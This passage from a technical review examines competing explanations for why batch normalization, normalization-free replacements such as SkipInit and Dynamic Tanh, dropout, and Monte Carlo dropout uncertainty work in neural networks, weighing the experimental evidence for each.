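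Without normalization, the branch of a residual block adds as much variance as the skip connection carries, so the total doubles at every block and grows more than 1,000-fold after ten. With normalization inside the branch, the branch's output has a variance of about 1 however large the block's input is, so the total grows by only about 1 per block. The branch of the 99th block supplies about 1% of the variance of that block's output. At the start of training, deep blocks therefore pass inputs forward and gradients back almost unchanged.

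If this account is right, shrinking the branches in some other way should make normalization unnecessary. De and Smith removed normalization and put a single learned multiplier at the end of each branch, a method they call SkipInit. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10, where *d* is the number of blocks.

| Network | 16 layers | 100 layers | 1,000 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization | 93.5% | 94.7% | 94.6% |
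| Multiplier starting at 0 | 93.3% | 94.2% | 94.3% |
| Multiplier starting at 1/√*d* | 93.0% | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| Multiplier starting at 1 | 93.0% | failed | failed |
| Each block's output divided by √2 | 92.4% | 88.9% | failed |

Dividing by √2 stops the activations from exploding but leaves the branch as strong as the skip connection, so the small multipliers must work by weakening the branch. De and Smith also ran something close to a test of batch normalization without this weakening effect. When they put the normalization on the skip path, where it doesn't shrink the branch relative to the skip connection, very deep networks no longer trained. Few explanations in this field have passed both kinds of test.

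They also disputed the importance of high learning rates, which both Santurkar and colleagues and *Understanding Batch Normalization* had emphasized. When they tuned the rate separately for each batch size, the best rates for small batches were similar with and without normalization, and far below the highest rates at which either kind of network could train. Normalization still improved accuracy. The higher rates it allowed helped only with large batches. On ImageNet, SkipInit nearly matched batch normalization's accuracy at 256 examples per batch (74.9% against 75.0%) but was well behind at 4,096 (70.8% against 74.9%).

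However, shrinking residual branches cannot explain why batch normalization helps networks that have none, such as the VGG network of 2018.

### Image classifiers without normalization

Brock, De and colleagues (2021), in *High-Performance Large-Scale Image Recognition Without Normalization*, listed four benefits of batch normalization in residual networks and supplied a replacement for each.

| Effect of batch normalization | Replacement |
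|---|---|
| Shrinks the residual branches | Fixed scaling factors and a learned multiplier starting at 0 |
| Removes the shared mean that functions like the ReLU create | Subtracting the mean of each unit's weights and dividing by their standard deviation |
| Reduces overfitting by adding noise | Dropout and randomly skipping blocks |
| Makes large batches efficient | Limiting each unit's gradient relative to the length of its weights |

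The fourth replacement was new. With a limit of 0.01, a unit whose weights have length 2 can receive a gradient of length at most 0.02. Earlier networks with only the first three replacements matched normalized networks at a batch size of 1,024 but did worse at 4,096 and above. With the fourth, the largest model reached 86.5% accuracy on ImageNet, a record at the time for training without extra data. A smaller model matched EfficientNet-B7, a leading batch-normalized classifier, and trained 8.7 times faster.

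Batch normalization is therefore not necessary for excellent image classification, but this experiment shows less about the separate mechanisms, because Brock and colleagues also redesigned the network and the four replacements work together. Their method also kept scale invariance. If a unit's original weights grow tenfold, dividing by their standard deviation removes the factor. SkipInit is a better test of that property because it doesn't rescale the weights, and its good results with small batches suggest that residual networks don't need scale invariance at those batch sizes.

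### Transformers with a squashing function

Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, handle text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. They usually use either layer normalization, which computes a mean and variance over one token's activations instead of over a batch, or RMSNorm, a variant that leaves out the mean.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, plotted the outputs of trained layer normalization layers against their inputs. In deeper layers the points formed an S-shaped curve: nearly straight in the middle, where about 99% of them lay, and flat at the extremes. The operation is linear for any one token. But tokens with extreme activations have large standard deviations, so normalization divides them by more, and together the many straight lines make a curve. Zhu and colleagues replaced each normalization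 layer with a function of this shape, which they call Dynamic Tanh:

DyT(*x*) = *γ* tanh(*αx*) + *β*

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1, and *α* is a single number learned for each layer. Without computing a mean or variance, the function turns an activation of 0.2 into about 0.10, 2 into 0.76 and 50 into 1.00 when *α* = 0.5, *γ* = 1 and *β* = 0.

A standard image transformer scored 82.5% on ImageNet with the function tanh(*αx*), where *α* is learned, and 82.3% with layer normalization. Language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters ended training within 0.01 of the loss of their normalized versions, although the starting values of *α* had to be tuned carefully. Without the tanh, the image transformer reached 61.0% before training diverged. During training, *α* closely followed one over the standard deviation of the layer's inputs, so the network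 learned part of what normalization would have computed.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that normalization is important because it squashes extreme values, but their results show only that Dynamic Tanh needs its squashing. In a separate comparison, they tuned the learning rate for each replacement. Dynamic Tanh scored 82.8%, and a method that instead limits how much each layer's weights can amplify their input scored 82.5%, both slightly above layer normalization. SkipInit scored only 74.1%, so weakening the residual branches at the start of training is not enough for these transformers. Dynamic Tanh performed poorly as a replacement for batch normalization in classic residual image classifiers. *Geometry, Not Statistics* (2026) proposes a normalization-free design for both transformers and residual image classifiers.

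Later work casts doubt on the idea that Dynamic Tanh works by imitating normalization. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) derives Dynamic Tanh from RMSNorm and shows that a related function, based on an inverse square root, treats outliers more as normalization does. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) included a function of that form in a search over many shapes. It scored 82.3% on the image task, compared with 82.6% for tanh and 82.8% for the error function (erf), which scored highest. The gaps are small, but they provide no evidence that imitating normalization more closely works better.

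Chen and colleagues found that good replacements for normalization have outputs balanced around zero, respond to small inputs, never reverse direction and do not grow too fast. A strict upper limit on the output helped slightly but was unnecessary, since functions that grow like a logarithm also trained. In every architecture tested, the erf models had a higher loss on their training data than normalized models but did as well or better on new data. Their advantage therefore seems to be less overfitting, whereas the original case for normalization was faster optimization. Seven years after Santurkar and colleagues' experiments, Chen and colleagues suggested that balanced outputs could help by reducing internal covariate shift, but they reported no measurement of the shift.

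Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, gradually turned ordinary normalization layers into fixed linear maps during training. These maps neither compute statistics nor squash activations. Replacing the inner normalization layers this way raised the loss on new data only slightly. The last normalization layer served a different purpose, keeping the activations used for the final prediction at a steady scale, and an added penalty on that scale could replace it. Zhu and colleagues saw training diverge when they left out tanh from the start. Together, these results suggest that the inner layers need normalization or squashing mainly early in training.

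### Which explanations fit together

Most of these accounts can be true at once because they apply to different networks or different stages of training. Together, exploding gradients and shrinking branches explain why very deep normalized networks fail without skip connections and succeed with them. Yang and colleagues' result contradicts the idea that normalization always smooths the loss, but not the measurements on the VGG network, since they found that gradients in a similar 19-layer network soon evened out relative to the weights. The remaining conflict is over whether high learning rates are the main benefit. For residual networks, De and Smith have the better evidence because they varied the batch size and tuned every competing method.

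Smoothness was accepted too quickly as the general explanation. Santurkar and colleagues defined and measured their proposed mechanism far better than Ioffe and Szegedy had, but their evidence had the same gap, because smoothness and normalization changed together in their experiments. The alternative normalizers they tried also smoothed the loss, but shared other properties with batch normalization, including scale invariance. Santurkar and colleagues left out residual networks because skip connections seemed to bring similar benefits and would have confused the comparison, but this excluded the networks where normalization mattered most. In 2021, Brock and colleagues nevertheless gave smoothing as the reason normalized networks tolerate high learning rates.

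Scale invariance makes it possible to run a blocking test on paper. If we divide all the weights that feed normalization layers by 10, and their learning rate by 100, the network computes exactly the same outputs at every later step under plain gradient descent, although the loss is now 100 times more sharply curved in those weights. The benefit of normalization therefore remains without smoothness as measured in 2018. A defender of the smoothness explanation could answer that the relevant smoothness is relative to the length of the weights. That is plausible, but it is a different mediator and needs its own measurements.

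## Dropout and the co-adaptation of units

Dropout deliberately adds noise to training by setting a random subset of a network's activations to zero at each step. It adds much more noise than batch normalization, which adds a little as a side effect. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012) introduced dropout to reduce overfitting, and its title includes the stated mechanism.

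### The procedure

For each training example, dropout sets each unit's activation to zero with probability *q*, the dropout rate. With *q* = 0.5, the activations 2, 4, 6 and 8 might become 2, 0, 0 and 8 for one example and 0, 4, 6 and 0 for the next. The gradient calculation then covers only the units that remain.

After training, every unit is present, so with *q* = 0.5 the next layer would receive about twice the total input it received during training. Hinton and colleagues corrected for this by halving the weights leaving each unit. The general rule is to multiply them by 1 − *q*. An equivalent method divides the surviving activations by 1 − *q* during training, so that 2, 0, 0 and 8 become 4, 0, 0 and 16, and does not scale the weights afterward.

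The second method multiplies each activation by a random number *m*, the mask, which is 0 with probability *q* and 1/(1 − *q*) otherwise. Its mean is 1. The mean of its square is (1 − *q*) × 1/(1 − *q*)² = 1/(1 − *q*), so its variance is

1/(1 − *q*) − 1 = *q*/(1 − *q*)

This is 1 at a dropout rate of 0.5 and about 0.11 at a rate of 0.1.

### Two explanations and the evidence for them

Hinton and colleagues describe a co-adapted unit as one that helps only alongside several other specific units. Such units can learn to correct one another's mistakes on the training data, but the corrections may fail on new data. When dropout might remove any of the other units, each unit has to learn something useful in many different contexts. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, compare this to conspiracies, arguing that ten plots of five people each are more likely to cause havoc than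 one plot that needs fifty people to play their parts correctly.

The other explanation is that dropout averages many models. A network with *N* units contains 2^*N* subnetworks, which share their weights, and dropout trains a randomly chosen one on each example. Averaging the predictions of many models usually improves them, and the full network with reduced weights approximates such an average with little computation. Hinton and colleagues note that for a network with one hidden layer and a standard output layer for class probabilities, the full network's prediction exactly matches the geometric mean of all 2^*N* predictions.

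The two papers reported lower error rates on images, speech and text:

| Task | Error without dropout | Error with dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition (TIMIT) | 22.7% | 19.7% |
| Image classification (ImageNet) | 48.6% | 42.4% |
| Image classification (CIFAR-10) | 16.6% | 15.6% |
| Image classification (CIFAR-100) | 43.5% | 37.2% |
| News articles in 50 classes (Reuters) | 31.1% | 29.6% |

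Researchers often combined dropout with a limit on the length of each unit's incoming weight vector, which also reduced error. On handwritten digits, Srivastava and colleagues measured an error of 1.35% with the limit alone and 1.05% with the limit and dropout together.

The evidence about co-adaptation consisted of pictures. Srivastava and colleagues trained two autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input, on handwritten digits and plotted the weights of the hidden units. The individual patterns looked meaningless without dropout but looked like edges, strokes and spots with it. They concluded that dropout breaks up co-adaptations and that this is "probably the main reason" for its benefit. But a unit with a recognisable pattern can still depend on its neighbours, so the pictures are a poor measure of co-adaptation. The two autoencoders also had similar errors on test images,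 so even if the pictures do show less co-adaptation, the expected benefit did not appear in this experiment.

Srivastava and colleagues tested the averaging account by sampling subnetworks for each test image and averaging their predictions. Averaging about 50 subnetworks worked as well as using the full network with reduced weights, and averaging more improved on it by less than one standard deviation. The full network is therefore a good substitute for the average, but this doesn't show that averaging is why dropout helps.

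Another experiment in the same paper makes subnetworks look less important. Srivastava and colleagues multiplied each activation by a normally distributed random number, with the same mean and variance as the dropout mask, instead of deleting units. The error was 0.95% on handwritten digits and 12.5% on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.08% and 12.6% for ordinary dropout. The random numbers were practically never zero, so every unit was always present and there were no subnetworks to average. One can still describe the method as averaging over noisy versions of one network, an idea that later became the basis of a Bayesian reading of dropout, but the count of 2^*N* subnetworks no longer explains why it works.

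### A penalty that depends on the data

In a linear model, the noise adds a term to the training objective. Suppose two features contribute 3 and 2 to a correct prediction of 5. With *q* = 0.5, dropout doubles or deletes each contribution, so the prediction is 0, 4, 6 or 10 with equal probability. The average is still 5, but the average squared error is (25 + 1 + 1 + 25)/4 = 13. This equals the sum of the squared contributions, 9 + 4, times *q*/(1 − *q*), which is 1 here.

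If the contributions were 10 and −5, the prediction would still be 5 but the penalty would be 125. Here the second feature corrects the first, which is a very simple form of co-adaptation, and dropout penalizes it heavily. The original explanation therefore has a clear mathematical counterpart in linear models.

Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, extended this analysis to generalized linear models, a family that includes logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. For logistic regression, dropout adds approximately this penalty to the loss:

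½ · *q*/(1 − *q*) · Σᵢ Σⱼ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) *x*ᵢⱼ² *β*ⱼ²

Here *x*ᵢⱼ is the value of feature *j* in example *i*, *β*ⱼ is its weight, and *p*ᵢ is the predicted probability. An L2 penalty, the ordinary penalty on squared weights, penalizes a large weight regardless of the data. Dropout penalizes it only on examples where the feature is present and the prediction is uncertain. A rare word that makes a document's topic clear can therefore have a large weight with little penalty.

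Wager and colleagues checked this on simulated data with 50 useful features, each present in 4% of examples, and 1,000 useless features that were always present. On test examples containing some of the useful features, accuracy was 73% with dropout and 66% with an L2 penalty. In a footnote they qualify the claim about rare features, saying that dropout rewards those that are "rare and positively co-adapted with other features", because such combinations make predictions confident. Even in this simple family of models, dropout can favour features that reinforce one another, though it discourages those that cancel one another.

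### Networks that co-adapt because of dropout

In networks with hidden layers, dropout can even favor units that depend on one another. Helmbold and Long (2017), in *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks*, consider a network that should output 1 when all its inputs are 1, and 0 when all are 0. Adding up the inputs with positive weights does this perfectly. Under dropout, however, the total varies with the number of surviving inputs, which raises the loss. Helmbold and Long prove that with more than 18 inputs and wide enough hidden layers, every network that minimizes the average dropout loss has at least one negative weight.

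Their construction shows what the negative weights are for. With three inputs, it uses a block of three hidden units:

- unit 1 has weights 1, 0, 0
- unit 2 has weights −1, 1, 0
- unit 3 has weights −1, −1, 1

With ReLU activations, unit 1 is active if the first input survives dropout, unit 2 if the second survives and the first does not, and unit 3 if only the third survives. Exactly one unit is active whenever any input survives, so the block's total stays constant in those cases. Unit 3 alone would be a very poor detector, since it responds to only one of the eight possible patterns of survivors, but the units work as a set, and the set is useful because of dropout.

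Helmbold and Long say only that this is "arguably" co-adaptation. The theorem concerns the best possible weights for a very simple task, so it does not show how often trained networks behave this way, but it does refute the claim that dropout always discourages co-adaptation. Dropout also acts on the hidden units themselves, so the network needs many copies of the block, and part of a wide layer may end up suppressing artificial noise instead of fitting the data.

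The description of dropout as a penalty also needs revision for deeper networks. Wager and colleagues proved that the penalty is never negative in generalized linear models. Helmbold and Long give a counterexample for deeper networks, with two inputs, two hidden units, all weights equal to 1, and a target of 8 for the inputs 1 and −1. Without dropout, the inputs cancel, so the output is 0 and the squared error is 64. With *q* = 0.5, dropout sometimes removes only the −1, and the output is then 8 if both hidden units survive and 4 if one does. Of the 16 equally likely masks, one gives an error of 0, two give 16 and thirteen give 64, for an average of 54. The penalty is therefore −10. It is negative only because the target is high, so in networks with hidden layers the penalty can depend on the targets as well as on the model.

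### Separating the penalty from the noise

Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020), in *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*, separated two ways in which dropout could reduce overfitting. The explicit effect comes from the change in the average training objective. For an input *x*, a network *F* and a loss *ℓ*, it is

*R*(*x*) = E[*ℓ*(*F*(*x*, *m*))] − *ℓ*(*F*(*x*))

where E is the average over random masks *m*. The implicit effect comes from the noise in the updates, because ordinary dropout draws only one mask per example at each step instead of computing the average.

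Wei and colleagues reduced only the noise by drawing *k* masks for each example and averaging the losses. This leaves the expected objective unchanged but divides the variance of the gradient noise from the masks by *k*. They trained LSTMs, networks that read text one token at a time, on two small text datasets, Penn Treebank and WikiText-2. Performance on held-out text got markedly worse as *k* rose. The networks still did better with *k* = 32 than with no dropout, so the penalty and the noise both seemed to help.

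They then put the noise back. For each example, they computed two more gradients with independent masks and took the difference, which has mean zero and twice the covariance *C* of ordinary dropout noise. Multiplying the difference by √(½(1 − 1/*k*)) gives noise with covariance (1 − 1/*k*)*C*. Averaging over *k* masks had left noise with covariance *C*/*k*, so adding the new noise brings the total back to *C*. With *k* = 4, this restored the performance of ordinary dropout.

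Wei and colleagues also replaced dropout with formulas. Masking changes an activation *h*ⱼ by (*m* − 1)*h*ⱼ, which has mean zero and variance *q*/(1 − *q*) · *h*ⱼ². (They print the factor as *q*/(*q* − 1), which is negative and so cannot be a variance.) Expanding the loss around the unmasked activations removes the first-order term on average and leaves

*R*(*x*) ≈ ½ · *q*/(1 − *q*) · Σⱼ *h*ⱼ² · ∂²*ℓ*/∂*h*ⱼ²

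The penalty is large when a unit is strongly active and the loss curves sharply as its activation changes. Wei and colleagues kept only the part of the curvature that comes from the loss as a function of the network's outputs. That part is never negative, so their formula leaves out cases like Helmbold and Long's. The formula gives most weight to next tokens whose predicted probability *p* is near 0.5, because it includes the factor *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5 and about 0.01 when *p* is 0.01 or 0.99. A second formula generates the update noise.

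Perplexity measures uncertainty about the next token, and lower is better. The results on Penn Treebank were:

| Training method | Best validation perplexity |
|---|---|
| No dropout | about 120 |
| L2 penalty, tuned | 112.0 |
| Explicit formula only | 84.5 |
| Ordinary dropout | 73.8 |
| Explicit formula and noise formula | 73.0 |

The explicit formula alone recovered about three-quarters of dropout's improvement, and both formulas together recovered all of it. When Wei and colleagues gave every token equal weight in the penalty, perplexity was 108.8, hardly better than with an L2 penalty. The weighting is therefore important to the mechanism, and neither of the original explanations includes it.

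The noise mattered much less with more data. On the full WikiText-103 collection of 103 million tokens, Transformer-XL, a transformer that can use long stretches of earlier text, had a perplexity of 29.5 without regularization and 23.4 with ordinary dropout. Averaging over two or four masks gave 23.1, so reducing the noise did no harm. The explicit formula alone gave 24.1, slightly worse than dropout. On a fifth of the data, averaging over four masks raised perplexity from 46.1 to 47.4. An explanation based on only one dataset could easily have overstated or missed the role of noise.

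These replacements neither delete units nor average subnetworks. They may still reduce co-adaptation, since the explicit formula penalizes each unit's influence separately and so discourages units from correcting one another, as in the linear example. Wei and colleagues did not measure co-adaptation.

### Explanations based on gradients

Hahn and Choi (2018), in *Understanding Dropout as an Optimization Trick*, doubt that preventing co-adaptation fully explains why dropout works. They suggest that dropout helps units in the flat regions of their activation functions, because random changes to a unit's input sometimes move it back to where the slope is larger. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, gradients were about five times larger with dropout.

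To test whether larger gradients could substitute for dropout, they added a tiny sawtooth to the activation function. The sawtooth changed the output by less than a ten-thousandth but had a slope of 1 almost everywhere, so gradients could flow through the function's flat regions. Accuracy was 98.23% for the plain network, 98.40% with dropout and 98.35% with the sawtooth. The sawtooth recovered most of dropout's gain, but that gain was only 0.17 points on an easy task. The larger gradients under dropout may also have a simpler cause, since dropout keeps a network from fitting its training examples closely, and gradients shrink as the fit improves.

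Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Dropout Reduces Underfitting*, found that dropout made the gradients in an image transformer smaller but more consistent. For about the first 1,000 steps, gradients from different batches pointed in more similar directions and were closer to the gradient over the whole dataset. The researchers therefore tried using dropout only early in training, in models too small to fit the data well. In the smallest transformer, early dropout raised accuracy on ImageNet from 76.3% to 76.7% and lowered the final training loss from 3.033 to 2.991. Using dropout throughout training reduced accuracy to 71.5%.

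The lower training loss is hard to explain if dropout only prevents overfitting. Liu and colleagues attribute it to the more accurate gradients, and two results fit this. Early dropout brought no meaningful gain with batches of 8,192 images, whose gradients are already fairly accurate, or in a larger transformer that was prone to overfitting. The timing fits less well. At their usual batch size, 1,000 steps is a little over three passes through the data, yet early dropout worked when it lasted anywhere from 5 to 300 passes, and for most of that time it was making the gradients less accurate.

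Hillier, Guertler and colleagues (2024), in *STLM Engineering Report*, repeated the measurement in a small language model and found that gradient directions varied more with dropout than without it throughout training. Their notation could mean either cosine similarity or cosine distance between gradients, and the finding holds only if it means distance. Gradually reducing dropout to zero early in training still improved perplexity slightly, from 2.29 to 2.26. If the measurement is right, the improvement in this model came from something other than reduced variation in gradient directions.

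### Language models that see each text once

Single-epoch language-model pretraining tests whether dropout's benefits carry over to a setting where the model has little opportunity to overfit, because it sees each text only once. Dropout rates had already fallen from 0.5 in 2012 to 0.1 in BERT and GPT-2, two early transformer language models, and many later models omitted dropout. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) tested this choice directly by training BERT-base, which learns to fill in missing words, and Pythia, which predicts the next token, at 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters.

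Models trained without dropout had lower loss on held-out text. Without dropout, the Pythia models also did better on a grammar test, and BERT did better at answering questions and marginally better at judging whether one sentence follows from another. In the larger Pythia model, a dropout rate of 0.15 did less harm than 0.3. Early dropout, which ended abruptly 35% of the way through training, was also worse than none. Hillier and colleagues had also found a sudden cutoff harmful, at a perplexity of 2.33, while their gradual schedule helped. The 2025 experiments are strong evidence against ordinary dropout in this setting but don't rule out a small gain from a better early schedule.

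This result fits the co-adaptation account reasonably well, because Hinton and colleagues proposed that account to explain why dropout reduces overfitting. It fits less well with the view that dropout helps mainly by averaging many models. Averaging should also help on fresh data, unless training each subnetwork's units separately weakens them by more than averaging helps.

### Does dropout make units more independent?

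The best theoretical support for the original idea comes from *Analytic theory of dropout regularization* (Mori and Mignacco, 2025). Mori and Mignacco study a student network with one hidden layer that learns to imitate a fixed teacher network from noisy answers. They derive equations that exactly describe the whole course of training in the limit of very many inputs, and simulations agree with these equations.

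In the simplest case, a student with two hidden units learns from a teacher with one. Each student unit's weights are a multiple of the teacher's weights plus an error. When the network adds its units together, the two errors partly cancel if they are unrelated but reinforce each other if they are similar. Without dropout, both units learn from the same examples and pick up similar errors. With a dropout rate of 0.32, each unit sometimes trains without the other, and the correlation between their errors falls substantially. Each unit also matches the teacher less closely, because it receives fewer updates, but the network as a whole predicts better.

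The best dropout rate is close to zero when the answers contain no noise, and it rises with the noise and the number of hidden units. Too much dropout can stop units from specializing in different parts of the task. Every example in this theory is new, so dropout can help even without repeated examples. The pretraining results show that this benefit may not outweigh dropout's drawbacks in a large transformer.

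Mori and Mignacco treat the correlation as a form of co-adaptation, but it differs from the dependence that Hinton and colleagues described. Two units with the same error are redundant, so either would work almost as well without the other. Helmbold and Long's units, by contrast, respond to different patterns and are useful only together. Dropout can reduce the first kind of relation and encourage the second, so the claim that it "prevents co-adaptation" can't be judged true or false without specifying which kind is meant. The benefit in the student network also comes from errors cancelling in a sum, which fits the averaging account as well as it fits the co-adaptation account.

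The old account is incomplete. Dropout does discourage some harmful relations between units, and mathematical analysis shows how it does so in linear models and small student networks. But the account fails as a general explanation because dropout can also favour dependence between units, and because part of its effect on small text datasets comes from update noise, which the account leaves out. Wei and colleagues' penalty and noise explain far more of the measured benefit in language models. To find out how much of that benefit depends on changes in co-adaptation, an experimenter would have to choose one definition of co-adaptation and run a blocking test on it.

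## Dropout used to measure uncertainty

A network trained with dropout normally makes its predictions with every unit present. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving dropout on and running the network many times on the same input. Each run turns off a different random set of units, so the outputs differ. Their average is the prediction, and their spread serves as a measure of the model's uncertainty. If five runs give 18, 20, 21, 19 and 22, the prediction is 20 and the variance is 2. The method became known as Monte Carlo dropout, after the general name for estimation by random sampling.

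An ordinary network produces an answer for any input, however strange, and a classifier can assign a probability near 1 to the wrong class. Gal and Ghahramani wanted a measure of uncertainty, so that a post office sorting letters by zip code, or a system in a nuclear power plant, could pass doubtful cases to a person. Their method worked on networks already trained with dropout, so it needed no new training.

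### What a posterior measures

*Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring* (Weiss and Tonella, 2021) uses handwritten digits to illustrate two sources of uncertainty about a prediction. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the outcome. Some scrawls could be either a 1 or a 4, and no amount of training data would settle which the writer meant. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge and shrinks with more data. A Roman numeral IV is clearly a 4, but a network trained without Roman numerals has no basis for recognising it. In Monte Carlo dropout, the spread of predictions across passes represents epistemic uncertainty, and Gal and Ghahramani add a constant for noise.

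Bayesian statistics gives epistemic uncertainty an exact meaning. It starts with a prior *p*(*θ*), a probability distribution over the possible parameters *θ* before any data arrive. The posterior is the distribution after seeing the data *D*:

*p*(*θ* | *D*) = *p*(*D* | *θ*) *p*(*θ*) / *p*(*D*)

Parameters that fit the data badly lose probability, so the posterior normally narrows as data accumulate. Where data are scarce, many functions remain possible, so predictions made with different parameters drawn from the posterior differ.

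Nobody can compute the exact posterior over a large network's weights. Variational inference instead searches a simple family of distributions for the member closest to the posterior. Each distribution in the dropout family consists of one set of weights with units deleted at random. Gal and Ghahramani argue that ordinary dropout training with an L2 penalty already performs this search. They call a network with dropout before every layer of weights "mathematically equivalent" to an approximation of a deep Gaussian process, a Bayesian model built from layers of random functions.

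The stated mechanism is therefore that the spread of predictions under dropout approximates the posterior spread, which is wide where data are lacking. But even the closest distribution in the approximating family can be far from the posterior, and the derivation puts no limit on how far.

### The evidence of 2015

Gal and Ghahramani tested some networks on inputs unlike their training data. They trained networks on about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide in the air over Hawaii and asked for predictions outside the period covered. The predictions were poor, but their spread grew with distance from the data in a ReLU network, while it stayed bounded in a tanh network. Gal and Ghahramani also showed a digit classifier a 1 gradually rotated through 12 positions. It labelled two of the intermediate images as 5, with a very large spread.

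Gal and Ghahramani's main numerical evidence came from ten regression datasets, where Monte Carlo dropout beat two specialised Bayesian methods on log-likelihood, a score for how much probability a model gave to the true outcomes. This is weak evidence about unfamiliar inputs, because the test examples were random samples from the same datasets. The score also depends on accuracy and on the constant added for noise, which they tuned. On Boston house prices, dropout scored −2.46 and the other two methods −2.57 and −2.90. With the dropout rate set to zero, the network's predictions had no spread but it still scored −2.59, so most of the lead over the weaker method did not come from the spread.

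### A linear predictor

Ian Osband objected in a 2016 workshop paper, *Risk versus Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, and Verdoja and Kyrki (2021), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, later corrected and extended the derivation. The objection needs only a predictor that adds up weights *w*ⱼ times activations *a*ⱼ. Since the dropout mask has variance *q*/(1 − *q*) at dropout rate *q*, the variance of the prediction is

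*q*/(1 − *q*) · Σⱼ (*w*ⱼ*a*ⱼ)²

Take two weights of 0.5, activations of 1 and *q* = 0.5. The passes give 0, 1, 1 or 2 with equal probability, so the variance is 0.5. The number of training examples does not appear in the formula. Dropout training produces these weights whenever the outcomes average 1.5, whether there are ten examples or ten million. (The mean prediction of 1 is too low, a bias that becomes negligible with many units.)

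If each weight in this predictor has a normal prior with variance 1 and the noise also has variance 1, the exact posterior variance of the prediction after *n* examples is 2/(2*n* + 1).

| Training examples | Posterior variance | Monte Carlo dropout variance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.095 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0000001 | 0.5 |

The dropout spread fails this theoretical test, and it doesn't track noise in the outcomes either. Verdoja and Kyrki trained a linear predictor with 500 weights on outcomes averaging 10. At a dropout rate of 0.2, making the noise ten times larger raised the variance of the predictions only from 0.058 to 0.076, a difference they attributed to sampling. Raising the dropout rate to 0.5 had a much larger effect, giving variances of 0.214 and 0.249 at the same two noise levels.

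The spread also grows in proportion to the value predicted. In such a predictor, giving a temperature as 293 kelvin instead of 20 degrees Celsius would make the standard deviation about 15 times larger, though changing the units adds no uncertainty. Verdoja and Kyrki saw similar scaling in small non-linear networks. When they added a bias to the last layer and trained the network on noisy outcomes with a constant mean, the spread vanished because the network stored the mean in the bias, which dropout never deletes.

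Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove more generally that for any network trained with a fixed dropout rate and a fixed weight penalty, duplicating every training example leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. They admit that the case is contrived. The result also assumes a fixed penalty, whereas in Gal and Ghahramani's derivation the penalty should fall as data accumulate. In the linear predictor, though, a weaker penalty allows larger weights, which widen the spread.

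A spread that never narrows leads to bad decisions. Thompson sampling chooses between actions by drawing one set of parameters from the posterior and taking the action that looks best under it. As the posterior narrows, it stops choosing the worse actions. Suppose that dropout with a rate of 0.5 supplies the draws, and that two units estimate the value of the better of two actions. Dropout removes both units in a quarter of the draws, so the worse action is chosen at least an eighth of the time, even after a million trials. Gal and Ghahramani had seen a symptom of this in their experiment with a simulated agent in a maze. Thompson sampling with dropout learned much faster than the standard method at first, then stopped improving, which they attributed to the agent still making random moves.

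### Gaps between the data

The linear predictor concerns the amount of data. The usefulness of a warning signal depends more on whether the spread widens on inputs unlike the training data. This can happen in a deep network because activations differ from input to input.

Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) prove in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* that a ReLU network with one hidden layer, and no dropout on its inputs, cannot be more uncertain between two groups of examples than at the more uncertain of the two. As the input moves along a straight line, each squared ReLU activation is zero or curves upward, so it is convex, meaning that it never rises above a straight line drawn between two of its points. The variance is a sum of these squared activations multiplied by squared weights, so it is convex too. If it is 0.01 at one group and 0.03 at the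 other, it can be at most 0.02 halfway between them. Near-exact methods gave a much larger uncertainty in the gap, so the approximation was at fault, not the Bayesian model.

Foong and colleagues prove that this limit disappears with two or more hidden layers, where some dropout network can match any continuous pattern of variance as closely as desired. But training often failed to find such a network, and deeper networks remained similarly overconfident.

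In *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation* (December 2025), Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik compared a dropout network with two Bayesian models, a Gaussian process and a Bayesian network whose posterior they sampled directly. They fitted each model to 15, 50 or 150 noisy points from a known wavy curve, with a gap in the middle. The dropout network had two hidden layers of 32 units and a dropout rate of 0.15. The Bayesian models' uncertainty grew in the gap and beyond the ends of the data. The spread of the dropout network's predictions stayed nearly constant, and was sometimes lower away from the data than near it. In a two-dimensional version the spread was again constant, although the network's errors were large in the region without training data.

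These were toy problems with small networks. Gal and Ghahramani had used layers of 1,024 units, and *Deep Insights*, a chapter of Gal's 2016 doctoral thesis, suggests that larger models show more uncertainty far from the data. The benchmarks also had different priors from the dropout network. The Gaussian process used a standard setting that makes uncertainty rise away from the data, and the Bayesian network used tanh where the dropout network used ReLU. The comparison therefore does not refute the 2015 mathematics, and Djupskås and colleagues call for more experiments before anyone rejects the method. But the comparison does show that a user can apply Monte Carlo dropout in an ordinary way and get no warning far from the data, where one is most needed.

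### Learning the dropout rate

The main reply to Osband is that the dropout rate should not be fixed. *Deep Insights* proves that in linear regression, a rate chosen by the variational objective goes to zero as data accumulate, so the spread does too, as a posterior's should. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, concede that a fixed rate is a "degeneracy", since the network can then reduce its spread only by shrinking weights it needs to fit the data. They replace the on-or-off mask with a smooth version so that gradient descent can learn a rate for each layer.

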